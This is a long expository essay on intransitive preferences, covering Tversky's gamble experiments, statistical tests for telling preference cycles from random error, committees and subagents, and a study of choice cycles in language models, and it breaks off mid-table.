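One of Tversky's subjects described the rule almost exactly. He said he chose the gamble with the higher prize when two gambles were close, such as a and b, and the one with the higher probability when they were far apart, such as a and e. When Tversky asked whether this might make his preferences intransitive, he didn't think so but wasn't sure. So people can know their own decision rule without knowing that it leads to a cycle.

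A threshold makes some sense when information is unreliable. In Tversky's example, an employer values intelligence far more than experience but knows that IQ scores are imprecise. If two candidates score within three points of each other, she treats them as equally bright and hires the more experienced one. This saves effort and keeps her from reading too much into noise. But an unreliable two-point difference is still weak evidence, and over a chain of comparisons, the differences she ignores can add up to one she would have thought decisive. The rule is a reasonable shortcut for a single choice, but I would not want an adviser to use it for a long series of them.

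The strict form of the rule is also easy to refute. The probabilities of a and e differ by more than the threshold, so the rule predicts that the agent will choose e however large a's prize becomes. But almost nobody would turn down a 7/24 chance of $5,000 for an 11/24 chance of $4. Tversky thought a rule with no trade-offs was likely to be too restrictive in many contexts. Birnbaum, Navarro-Martinez and colleagues (2016) report in *Risky decision making* that later experiments found systematic violations of the whole family of such rules.

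Tversky therefore proposed a more general model, in which the agent compares two options one dimension at a time. For each dimension it takes the difference in subjective value, applies an increasing function φ to it, and adds up the results. It prefers x to y when

φ₁(u₁(x₁) − u₁(y₁)) + … + φₙ(uₙ(xₙ) − uₙ(yₙ)) > 0.

Each φ treats advantages and disadvantages symmetrically, so φ(−d) = −φ(d). The lexicographic semiorder is a limiting case in which one of these functions is flat near zero. The regret rule also fits the model, with states as the dimensions and φ(d) = d|d|/3.

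He then proved when such an agent has transitive preferences. With three or more dimensions, its preferences are transitive only if every φ is a straight line, in which case the model reduces to adding up utilities. With two dimensions, the functions may curve, but they must have the same shape up to a change of scale. This is why the die example needed three states. With only two, the agent that uses d|d| would never have cyclic preferences, whatever the payoffs.

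The theorem also shows that an agent with curved functions may weigh every feature of every option and still have a cycle somewhere in its preferences. But the theorem guarantees only that the cycle exists, and Tversky warned that it could be very hard to find without knowing the shape of the functions.

The order of presentation may also matter. Tversky expected people to compare options dimension by dimension when they see one dimension at a time, and to evaluate each option as a whole when they see one option at a time. A voter who hears all the candidates debate one issue after another is therefore more likely to have cyclic preferences than a voter who hears each candidate give a complete speech. Evidence that the order makes no difference would count against this account of how people choose.

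### Weighting probabilities

Agents can also break the axioms without having cyclic preferences. In Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, people replace probabilities with decision weights, which are usually higher than the probability when it is small and lower otherwise. A gamble that pays x with probability p and otherwise nothing has the value w(p)u(x), where w(p) is the decision weight.

Suppose that u(x) = x, w(1) = 1, w(0.8) = 0.6, w(0.25) = 0.29 and w(0.2) = 0.26. The agent prefers $30 for certain to an 80% chance of $40, because 30 is more than 0.6 × 40 = 24. If both chances of winning are cut to a quarter, a 25% chance of $30 is worth 0.29 × 30 = 8.7 and a 20% chance of $40 is worth 0.26 × 40 = 10.4, so the agent switches to the larger prize. This violates independence, because each new option is just a 25% chance of getting the corresponding original option and a 75% chance of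 getting nothing.

An agent that only weights probabilities still gives each gamble a value that doesn't depend on the alternatives. It ranks gambles by these values, so its preferences are transitive, and no choice of weights can produce the cycle in Tversky's five gambles. In the three-state example, it is indifferent between A, B and C because they offer the same payoffs with the same probabilities. A regretful agent can also violate independence, and with suitable utilities it makes the Allais choices. An observer can tell the two agents apart by changing which state pays which prize while keeping each gamble's probabilities the same. This may change the regretful agent's choice, but it should not affect the agent that only weights probabilities.

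A genuine cycle would refute probability weighting, but so would some transitive behaviour. Cumulative prospect theory, the later version, applies weights to the chance of winning at least a given amount. This guarantees that the agent never picks a gamble when another gives it at least as good a chance of reaching every amount and a better chance of reaching some. Birnbaum and colleagues describe a pair of gambles that tests this:

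- G+ pays $96 with probability 0.90, $14 with probability 0.05 and $12 with probability 0.05.
- G− pays $96 with probability 0.85, $90 with probability 0.05 and $12 with probability 0.10.

G+ is better by this standard, but in an earlier experiment with four such pairs, about 70% of undergraduates chose the worse gamble, a result that no weighting function can explain.

Someone who weights probabilities may know that a chance is 80% and still care a great deal about being certain, as Allais thought prudent people do. The choice of G− is harder to defend. When Birnbaum split both gambles into four matching branches, so that people could compare them line by line, only about 10% chose the worse one. The split didn't change the chances or prizes, so most people who picked G− were probably not expressing a preference they would stand by.

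## Telling a preference cycle from random error

The rules in the last section always give the same answer to the same question, but people often don't. Butler and Pogrebna gave 100 students the same choices between gambles twice, and the students repeated their first answer only about 68% of the time. So a student who picks A over B, B over C and C over A may have a preference cycle, or she may have an ordinary ranking and have made one error.

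Accidental cycles are common. Three options make three pairs, and the choices between them can turn out in eight ways. Two of the eight are cycles, so someone who is indifferent and flips a coin for each pair will produce a cycle a quarter of the time. Five options contain ten sets of three, so the same person will produce an average of 2.5 three-option cycles. An outsider can plan around a cycle that recurs whenever the choices are repeated, but cycles produced by coin flips don't recur reliably.

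### Utilities with noise

A random utility model keeps the utility function and adds noise. At each choice, a random disturbance ε shifts the utility of each option, and the agent picks x over y when

u(x) + εₓ > u(y) + εᵧ.

Let p(x, y) be the probability that the agent picks x over y. Economists usually assume that the difference between the random disturbances to u(x) and u(y) is symmetric around zero, so it favours x by any given amount as often as it favours y by that amount. The agent then picks x at least half the time exactly when u(x) is at least u(y).

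This implies weak stochastic transitivity, which means that if the agent picks x over y at least half the time and y over z at least half the time, it picks x over z at least half the time. Under strong stochastic transitivity, p(x, z) must also be at least as large as the larger of p(x, y) and p(y, z). If someone picks x over y 70% of the time and y over z 80% of the time, she must pick x over z at least 50% of the time to satisfy the weak condition and at least 80% of the time to satisfy the strong one.

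The strong condition holds when the noise has the same distribution for every pair, because the utility gap between x and z is at least as large as the gap between x and y or between y and z. But sensible people can violate it. A traveller who is torn between Paris and Rome will always take Paris with a dollar off over Paris at full price. The dollar barely affects her choice between Paris and Rome, so she still picks each about half the time. The strong condition requires her to always pick the discounted Paris trip over Rome. This is why most experiments on cycles have tested the weak condition.

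The weak condition depends on symmetric noise, and nobody can observe the noise directly. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives an example in which the assumption fails. A doctoral student repeatedly offers his adviser two meeting places to choose between, from the alumni centre (A), the business library (B) and the coffee shop (C). She picks A over B two times in three, B over C two times in three, and C over A two times in three. She always picks the one nearer to where she taught that day. From nearest to farthest, the order is A, B, C on Mondays, B, C, A on Wednesdays and C, A, B on Fridays. Her ranking is consistent on any given day, but her choices across days violate weak stochastic transitivity.

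The adviser is a mixture of orderings, an agent that draws one of several consistent rankings at each choice and follows it. Mixtures also put a limit on choice frequencies. Take the three statements "x over y", "y over z" and "z over x". Any single ranking agrees with at least one of them and at most two. Averaging over the rankings that the agent might draw gives

1 ≤ p(x, y) + p(y, z) + p(z, x) ≤ 2,

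which is the triangle inequality. The adviser's three probabilities add up to exactly 2, so she just passes. A second adviser in the same example picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and C over A 30% of the time. Her total is 2.1, and no timetable of classes could produce it. For up to five options, the triangle inequalities for all sets of three are the only limits that a mixture places on choices between pairs. Larger sets bring further conditions.

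### Where choice frequencies mislead

The triangle inequality also has a counterexample, which Alós-Ferrer and colleagues adapt from the psychologist Michael Birnbaum. Someone always ranks x above y and y above z, but she chooses the wrong option 5% of the time between x and y, 5% of the time between y and z, and 25% of the time between x and z. Her choice probabilities are then p(x, y) = 0.95, p(y, z) = 0.95 and p(z, x) = 0.25, which add up to 2.15, more than the 2 that the inequality allows. An observer who relied on the inequality would wrongly conclude that she has no consistent ranking.

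The adviser fails the weak condition and passes the triangle inequality, while the person who slips does the reverse. An observer can therefore learn more by checking whether someone fails both. Suppose an agent draws rankings as the adviser does and also slips, with an error rate below one half that depends only on the pair on offer. Such slips pull every choice probability towards one half. If all three observed probabilities are above one half, the probabilities without slips must have been at least as high, and those cannot add up to more than 2. A cycle of three majorities with a total above 2 therefore rules out this class of explanations, but only if the frequencies are exact, and frequencies based on 20 choices per pair are far from exact.

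Both tests can also miss real cycles. If someone has cyclic preferences but chooses the option she likes less 40% of the time on every pair, her three probabilities are 0.6 and their total is 1.8, which satisfies the triangle inequality. Pooling choices across a group can hide cycles even more completely. Suppose a third of the people prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, another third have the opposite cycle, and the rest rank X above Y above Z. As a group, they choose X over Y, Y over Z and X over Z two thirds of the time each. These frequencies satisfy the weak condition, the strong condition and the triangle inequality, although two thirds of the people have cyclic preferences. The example comes from *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model* (Birnbaum, 2020).

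### Forty years of argument over five gambles

Tversky ran the first well-known experiment on individuals in 1969, using the five gambles with prizes between $4 and $5. He screened 18 volunteers and kept the eight who seemed most likely to have cycles. Each of them chose 20 times from each of the ten pairs, with other gambles in between so that they would not answer from memory. Almost all of them violated weak stochastic transitivity at least once. The screening was a reasonable way to find out whether cycles exist, but it means the experiment can't be used to estimate how common they are.

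In 1985 the mathematical psychologists Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed Tversky's data and found that only one of the violations was statistically significant. They objected to the way the violations had been tested. When someone's true probabilities are close to one half, the observed frequencies will often fall on the wrong side of one half by chance. A standard likelihood-ratio test accounts for this, but its usual chi-squared distribution is wrong when the hypothesis is a set of inequalities and the best-fitting probabilities lie on the edge of the region those inequalities allow. Regenwetter and colleagues found more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over twenty years, but fewer than 25 of Iverson and Falmagne's.

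In 2005 Myung, Karabatsos and Iverson used Bayesian methods to compare several models of the same data. Their results supported Tversky's conclusion, but they did not include mixtures of orderings among the models.

Regenwetter and colleagues then applied the triangle inequality. Six of Tversky's eight subjects had frequencies outside its limits, but only one of these violations was statistically significant. They also ran their own version of the experiment with 18 unscreened undergraduates. One set of gambles had Tversky's probabilities with prizes in 2007 dollars, from $22.40 to $28. The gambles in a second set all had an expected value of $8.80, which should make the choices harder, and a third set offered gift certificates for things like coffee and film rentals. Each student again chose 20 times from every pair.

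Only one student, number 16, violated the triangle inequality significantly, and did so in both sets of cash gambles. Two significant results out of 54 is fewer than we would expect by chance at the 5% level. In 23 of the 54 cases, the frequencies fitted a mixture of orderings perfectly.

This is good evidence that strong, reliable cycles are rare with these gambles, but weaker evidence that people's preferences are transitive. To estimate the power of their test, Regenwetter and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with choice probabilities drawn at random from outside the limits, and the test detected 76.6% of them. But if a person has a cycle and an error rate above one third, her choice probabilities fall inside the limits, so the test cannot detect the cycle however many choices she makes. Regenwetter and colleagues acknowledge that a mixture of intransitive preferences might also fit the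 data, but they prefer a mixture of transitive ones because it is simpler.

Student 16's results are worth considering separately from the average over 18 people, because her p-values were below 0.01 in both sets of cash gambles. Two such results are harder to attribute to luck when they come from one person than when they come from two different people. Someone dealing with her would be unwise to assume she has a ranking just because most students do.

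### Cycles that people repeat

Butler and Pogrebna looked for cycles in a different place. They designed eleven sets of three gambles, ten of them to provoke cycles and one as a control. The strongest results came from the fourth set:

- X pays £15 with probability 2/3 and £3 otherwise.
- Y pays £10 for certain.
- Z pays £27 with probability 1/3 and £5 otherwise.

Someone who chooses the option more likely to win prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. In the first round, none of the 100 students showed this cycle, but 59 showed the opposite one, choosing Y over X, Z over Y and X over Z. In the second round, 26 repeated it.

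Leaving out the control, 26.5% of the patterns were cycles, barely more than the 25% that random choice would produce. The repetitions are stronger evidence that the cycles were not just random error. Someone choosing at random has about a 3% chance of producing the same cycle twice, but the students did so in 11.7% of cases. The 51 students who changed their answers least averaged 6.16 cycles out of a possible 20, against 4.63 for the other 49. If cycles came mainly from carelessness, the students who changed their answers more should have had more cycles.

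A mixture of orderings explains the repeated cycles better than coin flips do, but still not well. If a student draws a new ranking for each choice, independently of the others, the three probabilities along a cycle add up to at most 2. Their product is then at most (2/3)³, or 8/27, so she completes a particular cycle at most 30% of the time and repeats it at most 9% of the time. But 26 students in a hundred repeated the cycle in the fourth set, and 17 repeated the same kind of cycle in the tenth. Independent draws cannot easily explain these rates, even if every student had the mixture most favourable to cycles.

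Butler and Pogrebna also asked the students to choose from all three gambles at once. Anyone who draws a ranking with Y at the top will also choose Y over Z, so under a mixture of rankings Y cannot be the first choice from three more often than it beats Z. In the fourth set, Y beat Z in 35.5% of choices but was the first choice from three in 48.5% of them. This refutes a mixture that stays the same whatever the menu. But someone might use a consistent ranking to choose between pairs and weigh the gambles differently when she sees a third, so the result is stronger evidence of a menu effect than of cycles.

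### Separating true patterns from slips

Birnbaum's reanalysis makes fuller use of the repetitions by applying a true-and-error model. In this model, each person has a true pattern of preferences, which may or may not be a cycle, and makes random errors at a rate that depends on the pair. We can estimate that rate from how often people change their answers between rounds. Someone who errs with probability e gives different answers in the two rounds with probability 2e(1 − e). If 18% of people switch, e is 10%, and only 1% of people will have given the wrong answer both times.

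Now take a person with a consistent ranking that differs from the cycle on the third pair only. To show the cycle in both rounds, she has to slip on that pair twice and get the other two right twice, which happens with probability

(1 − e₁)²(1 − e₂)²e₃².

Birnbaum estimated error rates of 26%, 10% and 12% for the three pairs in the fourth set. At these rates, even people with the ranking most easily mistaken for the cycle would give the cyclic answers in both rounds only about 4% of the time. The full model adds up such probabilities for all eight true patterns. It has three error rates and eight proportions to estimate, and is fitted to the number of people who gave each of the 64 combinations of first and second answers.

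He found convincing evidence of a cycle in three of the eleven sets, the fourth, seventh and tenth. The estimated proportions of students whose true preferences formed a cycle were 51%, 34% and 38%, and the lower ends of the 95% confidence intervals were 40%, 19% and 24%. In all three sets the cycle ran in the opposite direction to the one predicted by backing the probable winner, so the rule that had guided Butler and Pogrebna's design did not explain the cycles they had found.

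Birnbaum considers regret a better fit. But the gambles were independent, so in his analysis a regret-type rule gives this cycle only if students compare the payoffs line by line, as if the first line of X and the first line of Z would come true together. Shuffling the lines would test this, because a cycle that depends on which payoffs are next to each other should then change.

The fourth set has the most cycles but also one of the worst fits. The model assumes that true preferences are the same in both rounds, so about as many students should leave a pattern as join it, but 33 students left the cycle and 13 joined. The students ranked all three gambles between the rounds, and writing down a ranking may have made some of them more consistent. The model fits the seventh and tenth sets well, so the evidence there is more reliable even though the proportions are smaller.

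A group model also has to assume that everyone makes errors at the same rate on a given pair of options. In *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, Birnbaum (2021) avoided this assumption by applying the model to one person at a time. He presented each choice 60 times, twice in each of 30 sessions, using gambles based on Butler and Pogrebna's design. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues report that most of the 22 participants made choices consistent with transitivity, but seven showed intransitive patterns at least part of the time.

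### When people compare feature by feature

These experiments may disagree because they used different gambles and showed them in different ways, which would be a simpler explanation than a statistical one. Tversky had expected the order of presentation to matter. *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (*Psychological Review*, 2026) tests the effect of presentation in three experiments, one of them a preregistered replication.

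The experiments put each choice on a single screen, so that nobody had to add up information across screens, and the analysis follows the method that Regenwetter and colleagues recommend. Some people still violated transitivity. People differed a great deal, but they kept to transitivity much more often when the layout helped them combine the features of each option. *Violations of choice transitivity depend on “within-attribute” vs. “within-alternative” processes*, an abstract that seems to describe the same work, reports that student participants violated transitivity more often when the screen grouped the information by attribute than when it grouped the same information by alternative.

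Ordinary carelessness doesn't easily explain this, unless one layout also makes people more careless. It suggests that a person may have cyclic preferences under one layout and a consistent ranking under another, and that an observer should record how the options were laid out as well as which one the agent chose.

### What response times add

All these tests use only what people chose, but Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also use how long people took to choose. Psychologists have known since the nineteenth century that people make fewer mistakes when the difference between two options is large, and evidence that they also answer faster goes back to 1902. A quick choice is therefore a sign of a strong preference, and a slow choice is a sign that the person was close to indifferent.

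The model starts from a strength-of-preference function v(x, y), which allows cycles. Each time the person chooses, she acts on a momentary strength w = v(x, y) + ε, where the noise ε averages zero but need not be symmetric. She picks x if w is positive and y if it is negative, and she chooses faster the further w is from zero.

Let F(x, y)(t) be the share of her choices of x that take no longer than t. She then picks x within time t on a share Qₓ(t) = p(x, y)F(x, y)(t) of all occasions. Let Qᵧ(t) be the corresponding share for y. The theorem says that v(x, y) is at least zero if

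Qₓ(t) ≥ Qᵧ(t) for every t,

and strictly positive if the inequality is also strict for some t. In other words, whatever deadline the observer sets, she must have picked x by then at least as often as y.

The proof is short. Each time t corresponds to a strength s, because stronger preferences give faster choices. She picks x within time t when w is at least s, and she picks y within time t when w is at most −s. The condition therefore means that

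Prob(w ≥ s) ≥ Prob(w ≤ −s) for every s > 0.

The mean of any random variable is the area under its upper tail minus the area under its lower tail, so

v(x, y) = E[w] = ∫₀^∞ [Prob(w ≥ s) − Prob(w ≤ −s)] ds.

The expression in brackets is never negative, so neither is the integral. If the inequality is strict at one time, continuity makes it strict over an interval, so the integral is positive.

The option a person chooses more often is not always the one she prefers. Suppose that w is close to +1 on 60% of occasions and close to −2 on the rest. She chooses x more often, but the average of w is about −0.2, so in this model she prefers y. This shows in her response times, because she chooses y faster. Among choices made within a short deadline, y is more common than x, so the condition for x fails.

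### Two people in a scanner

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the theorem to two experiments that other researchers had run. In one of them, Kalenscher and colleagues (2010) scanned the brains of 30 people while they chose between five gambles like Tversky's:

| Gamble | Prize | Probability of winning |
|---|---|---|
| y₁ | $500 | 0.29 |
| y₂ | $475 | 0.32 |
| y₃ | $450 | 0.35 |
| y₄ | $425 | 0.38 |
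| y₅ | $400 | 0.41 |

Subject 26 chose y₁ over y₂ 55% of the time, y₂ over y₃ 80% of the time, and y₃ over y₁ 60% of the time. Subject 27 chose y₅ over y₄ 65% of the time, y₄ over y₃ 90% of the time, and y₃ over y₅ 60% of the time. Both subjects violate weak stochastic transitivity, and their cycles look similar from the frequencies alone.

Subjects 26 and 27 differ in their response times. For subject 26, the condition holds for the first two pairs but fails for the third, because by some deadlines the subject had chosen y₁ more often than y₃, even though y₃ was chosen more often overall. An observer therefore cannot tell which of the two the subject prefers on average, and the apparent cycle is inconclusive. For subject 27, the condition holds for all three pairs, so under the model the cycle is real.

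Subject 27's cycle also has a recognisable form. The subject twice gave up $25 of the prize for a slightly better chance of winning, but would not give up $50 for the two improvements together. Tversky's threshold rule produces this pattern if the subject compares prizes first and ignores differences as small as $25. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found that the most frequent cycles in both experiments had this form: people accepted a series of small trade-offs, then reversed them all in a single choice.

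The other experiment, by Davis-Stober and colleagues (2015), had 60 participants. They chose from 20 pairs of gambles, 12 times in each of four conditions, which varied the graphics and whether there was a time limit. The main results are as follows:

| | Davis-Stober and colleagues | Kalenscher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60 | 30 |
| Choices from each pair | 48 | 20 |
| Average share of choices for which the method finds a preference | 57% | 77% |
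| Average share of possible cycles with a preference found on every pair | 21% | 54% |
| Median violation rate among those cycles | 19.69% | 9.09% |
| Range of violation rates | 2.25% to 40% | 0% to 50% |

A possible cycle here is any closed chain of options in the design, whether or not the person's preferences form a cycle along it. The violation rate is the share of these chains that were preference cycles, counting only chains where the method found a preference on every pair. The typical participant therefore had transitive preferences along most of the chains and intransitive preferences along a minority.

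Time limits made no significant difference to the rates in the first experiment, and people rarely reached the limit in either experiment. On average, the method confirmed 19% of the violations of weak stochastic transitivity in the first experiment and 40% in the second. The rest may be noise or genuine cycles.

### How far the conclusion holds

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues conclude that no model with transitive preferences and noise can explain the confirmed cycles, whether the preferences stay fixed or vary from one choice to the next. Their case against varying preferences rests on a simple fact about averages. Suppose a person has utility function uₖ with probability πₖ at each choice, and let ū(x) = Σₖ πₖuₖ(x) be her average utility for x. Her average strength of preference is

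v(x, y) = Σₖ πₖ[uₖ(x) − uₖ(y)] = ū(x) − ū(y).

These averages are differences in a single utility function, so they sum to zero around any cycle and cannot all be positive. If the response times show that v(x, y), v(y, z) and v(z, x) are all positive, she is not drawing from a fixed set of utility functions.

Suppose the adviser with three meeting places gets a utility of 2 from the nearest place, 1 from the next and 0 from the furthest. She prefers A to B by 1 on Mondays and Fridays, and B to A by 2 on Wednesdays, so her average preference between them is zero. If she chooses faster when her preference is stronger, she will pick B quickly on Wednesdays and A more slowly on the other two days. The condition therefore fails, and we don't infer a cycle from her choices.

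But suppose that she looks at a map and always takes two seconds. The condition then reduces to p(A, B) ≥ p(B, A), which holds, as do the conditions for the other two pairs. The method therefore attributes a cycle to someone who has a consistent ranking every day. The theorem is still correct, because she violates its assumption that stronger preferences give faster choices. A great deal of evidence supports that assumption for choices in general, but the argument needs the more specific assumption that, within each pair, a given time indicates the same strength of preference whichever option is chosen. Someone who presses the button quickly for a large prize out of habit, and more slowly when choosing better odds, could violate this second assumption without anyone noticing.

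The argument also assumes that the pair on offer does not affect which utility function she draws. If seeing two large prizes puts her in a daring mood, the averages for different pairs come from different distributions and can form a cycle. She could be described as having transitive preferences that change with her mood, or as having intransitive preferences. The choice of description makes little difference to a forecaster, who can predict her mood from the pair on offer.

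Defining preference as the sign of an average strength of preference is a substantial choice, because someone who picks x on six occasions out of ten may then count as preferring y if she feels strongly enough on the other four. The definition is sensible if strengths on different days are comparable, as they are when they measure how much money she would pay. If she has only a ranking each day, there are no strengths to average, and a mixture of rankings with unrelated response times could still explain the data.

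Sampling error is a more practical worry. The theorem concerns true probabilities and distributions of times, whereas Kalenscher and colleagues' experiment has only 20 choices per pair. Subject 27 chose y₃ over y₅ 12 times out of 20, and a fair coin would land heads at least that often about a quarter of the time. The three frequencies add up to 2.15, but the standard error of the total is about 0.17, so the total is not clearly above 2.

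Using response times doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a person is indifferent between two gambles and her choices are unrelated to her speed. If an observer orders 20 of her choices from fastest to slowest and keeps a running count for each gamble, there is about a 35% chance that one gamble never falls behind. The condition would then appear to hold, and the observer would conclude that she has a preference. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues smooth the distributions of times before they check the condition, which changes the figure somewhat but can't add information that 20 choices don't contain. When chance settles all three pairs in this way, a quarter of the results are cycles.

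The method found a preference for 77% of choices in that experiment, so most participants were clearly not indifferent throughout. But a single near-tie can turn two real preferences into an apparent cycle. The violation rates may therefore overstate how often people have cycles, although Alós-Ferrer and colleagues treat them as a lower limit. They found similar rates in the first and second halves of the sessions, which counts against fatigue as the cause but doesn't show that the same people had the same cycles in both halves.

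Other analyses of the same 30 people show the uncertainty. According to Alós-Ferrer and colleagues' review, Brown and colleagues found in 2015 that models allowing intransitive preferences best described seven of them, a fixed ranking with slips eight, and a mixture of orderings six. In 2020 Ranyard and colleagues found that a version of Tversky's additive model that violates weak stochastic transitivity fitted 14 well. Some people very likely have real cycles over gambles like these, given the cycles that Butler and Pogrebna's students repeated, but it is much less certain that subject 27 does.

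An outsider who can keep asking questions does better to run a new test than to keep analysing 20 old answers. She can write down the cycle she expects, ask the same three questions on another day with the order and layout shuffled, and see whether the cycle recurs.

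## Cycles produced by several consistent rankings

The adviser who always picks the nearest meeting place has a consistent ranking each day, and her choices form a cycle only when someone looks at them together over a whole term. Committees can produce cycles in a similar way, and some researchers argue that language models can too. The pattern an outsider sees depends on how the agent combines its rankings.

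### Three rules for the same three rankings

Suppose an agent contains three rankings of the same options:

- A over B over C
- B over C over A
- C over A over B

If the agent decides by majority vote, it picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each time by two votes to one. The Marquis de Condorcet analysed this voting paradox in 1785. An observer who sees only the results gets the same answer every time she repeats a question, and she cannot tell from those answers that each vote was close.

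An agent that requires unanimity gives up what it has only if the new option is higher in all three rankings. No swap between A, B and C meets this condition, so the agent has no preference between any two of them. Its preferences are incomplete, but they can't form a cycle, because if x is above y and y is above z in every ranking, x is also above z in every ranking. An observer could still mistakenly infer a cycle if she gave the agent A and offered B, then gave it B and offered C, then gave it C and offered A. The agent would keep what it had each time, and she would record that it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Swapping the starting option in each pair would produce the opposite cycle and reveal the mistake.

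If the agent draws one ranking at random for each question, it picks A over B two times in three, and likewise B over C and C over A, so its choice frequencies form a cycle. In one round of three questions, the agent shows this cycle with probability 8/27 and the reverse cycle with probability 1/27, so on average two rounds in three look coherent. If each draw lasts all day, as it does for the adviser, three questions on the same day never produce a cycle.

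| Rule | A against B | All three at once |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | A every time | No option beats both others, so the result depends on a further rule |
| Unanimity | Keeps whichever it has | Keeps whichever it has |
| Random draw | A two times in three | Each option one time in three |

### Several reasons in one head

Kenneth May's 1954 experiment on choosing marriage partners applied the voting paradox to a single person. The partners' rankings on intelligence, looks and wealth were the three listed above, with each criterion taking the place of a voter. Of the 62 students, 17 gave the cycle that results from preferring whichever partner in a pair is better on most criteria, and none gave the reverse cycle.

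The class as a whole also had a cycle. It preferred the first partner to the second by 39 to 23, the second to the third by 57 to 5, and the third to the first by 33 to 29. Without the 17 students who had cycles of their own, the second partner would have beaten the first by 23 to 22 and the class's cycle would have disappeared. So this group's cycle depended on those students, although Condorcet's paradox can occur even when every member's ranking is consistent.

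A person may also use different reasons for different menus. In *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) ask how many rankings are needed to explain a set of choices, if each choice only has to be the best available option in at least one ranking. Two rankings are enough to explain the cycle in which a person chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. Listed from best to worst, the ranking A, B, C explains the first two choices, and the ranking C, A, B explains the third.

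They warn that with N options, N − 1 rankings can explain any choices, provided the agent always makes the same choice from the same menu. If z is an option the agent does not choose from the full menu, it is enough to have one ranking for each other option x, with x first and z second. The ranking with x first explains every choice of x. When the agent chooses z, the menu must lack at least one option x, and z is the best available option in the ranking that starts with that x. An observer who needs nine rankings to explain choices among ten options has therefore learned nothing. The explanation becomes useful when the rankings are few, or when she can say in advance which ranking applies to which menu.

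A random draw with fixed weights is easier to refute, because the triangle inequality rules it out for any agent that goes round the cycle every time.

### Parts that can make a deal

In his 2019 essay *Why Subagents?*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth argued that vetoes explain how a market behaves. He wrote that a market of traders who each maximise utility need not maximise any utility of its own, because its final state depends on the path it takes. He also argued that any system that has incomplete preferences but cannot be exploited can be viewed as a committee of utility maximisers, or subagents.

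Four years later he changed his mind. John Wentworth and David Lorell, in *Why Not Subagents?*, imagine sharing a pizza and swapping it for another only when both of them like the new one better. Both rate cheese worst, at 0, and sausage best, at 4. They disagree about the toppings in between:

| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| David's utility | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| John's utility | 2 | 1 | 3 |

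John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni. No utility function fits the pair's choices. If the vetoes meant that the pair was indifferent, anchovy would have the same utility as both mushroom and pepperoni, but both men prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

The vetoes can leave them with mushroom when two swaps in a row would have got them pepperoni. They can fix this with a contract in which each gives up one veto. The pair then ranks sausage first, followed by pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese, and its preferences are complete.

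Whether both gain depends on the offers they expect. Suppose that one time in five they hold mushroom and someone offers them anchovy. The rest of the time they hold anchovy and someone offers them pepperoni. With the vetoes in place, David's average utility is 2.6 and John's is 1.2. The full contract would cut David's to 2.2, so he would refuse it. But if David gives up his veto with probability 1/4, they end up with anchovy as often as before, and pepperoni replaces mushroom. David's average rises to 2.8 and John's to 1.4. Wentworth and Lorell argue that suitable probabilities exist whenever there is a gap of this kind, so the members have a reason to turn themselves into a single utility maximiser. An outsider who has learned to expect a committee's refusals should therefore check from time to time whether its members have struck a deal.

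The argument has weak points, some of which its inventors acknowledge. It requires both men to expect the same offers, and to look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. If they could see that an offer of pepperoni was coming, they could accept anchovy on the way to it and leave their preferences incomplete. The contract is more useful when they don't know what offers to expect.

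The argument also requires parts that can bargain with each other. Traders and committee members can, but the adviser's Monday and Wednesday rankings cannot. The argument therefore gives no reason to expect an agent that draws its rankings at random to eventually stop cycling.

### Seven language models and four tasks

A language model is a program trained to predict the next word in text written by millions of people who disagree, so it might plausibly contain several rankings. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested this idea on seven models that anyone can download, with 7 to 35 billion parameters.

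Each model compared 50 items on each of four tasks. Two tasks have correct answers. In one, the model picks which of two American cities has more people, and in the other, which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. In the remaining two tasks, it picks which of two jokes is funnier and which of two people a runaway car should hit. The people come from the Moral Machine, an experiment on the ethics of self-driving cars. The researchers presented all 1,225 pairs in each task repeatedly, in both orders and four wordings, with random letters as labels.

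They first tested whether a single ranking with independent noise could explain the answers. Such a model implies strong stochastic transitivity. They put the items in order of their average win rate and measured the mean shortfall from that condition over all sets of three, with i ranked above j and j above k:

D = mean of max(0, max(p(i, j), p(j, k)) − p(i, k)).

They then simulated 1,000 data sets in which the probability of each choice depended only on the gap between the two items' average win rates. The real shortfall was significantly larger than the simulated one in nearly every case, and it stayed larger when they analysed each wording and order separately. Some of the violations are cycles. For example, the model GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

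However, someone with one fixed ranking, and so no cycle, can also fail the test by making more mistakes on one pair than on the others, as in Birnbaum's example. Failing the test rules out noise that is independent and works the same way for every item, but not random utility models in the broader sense economists use, which includes mixtures of rankings.

The violations also vary widely in size. With wording and order held fixed, the median excess of the real shortfall over the simulated one ranged from 0.0002, for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, to 0.092, for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas. Someone forecasting Qwen's answers about cities could ignore an excess that small.

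### How many rankings the mixture finds

Chawla and colleagues next fitted a mixture. The probability of choosing item i over item j is

p(i, j) = Σₖ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + exp(θⱼₖ − θᵢₖ))].

For each comparison, the agent draws component k with probability πₖ. With probability αₖ, it then chooses between the two items by coin flip. Otherwise, it compares their scores under that component, θᵢₖ and θⱼₖ, and the wider the gap, the more reliably it picks the higher-scoring item. This score-based choice follows the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning wins and losses into scores.

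The formula allowed up to five components. To count them, the researchers used a measure that depends on how evenly the weight is spread, so that two equal components count as 2 and a split of 90% to 10% counts as about 1.4. The results were as follows, with an asterisk where the fitting procedure did not converge well:

| | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
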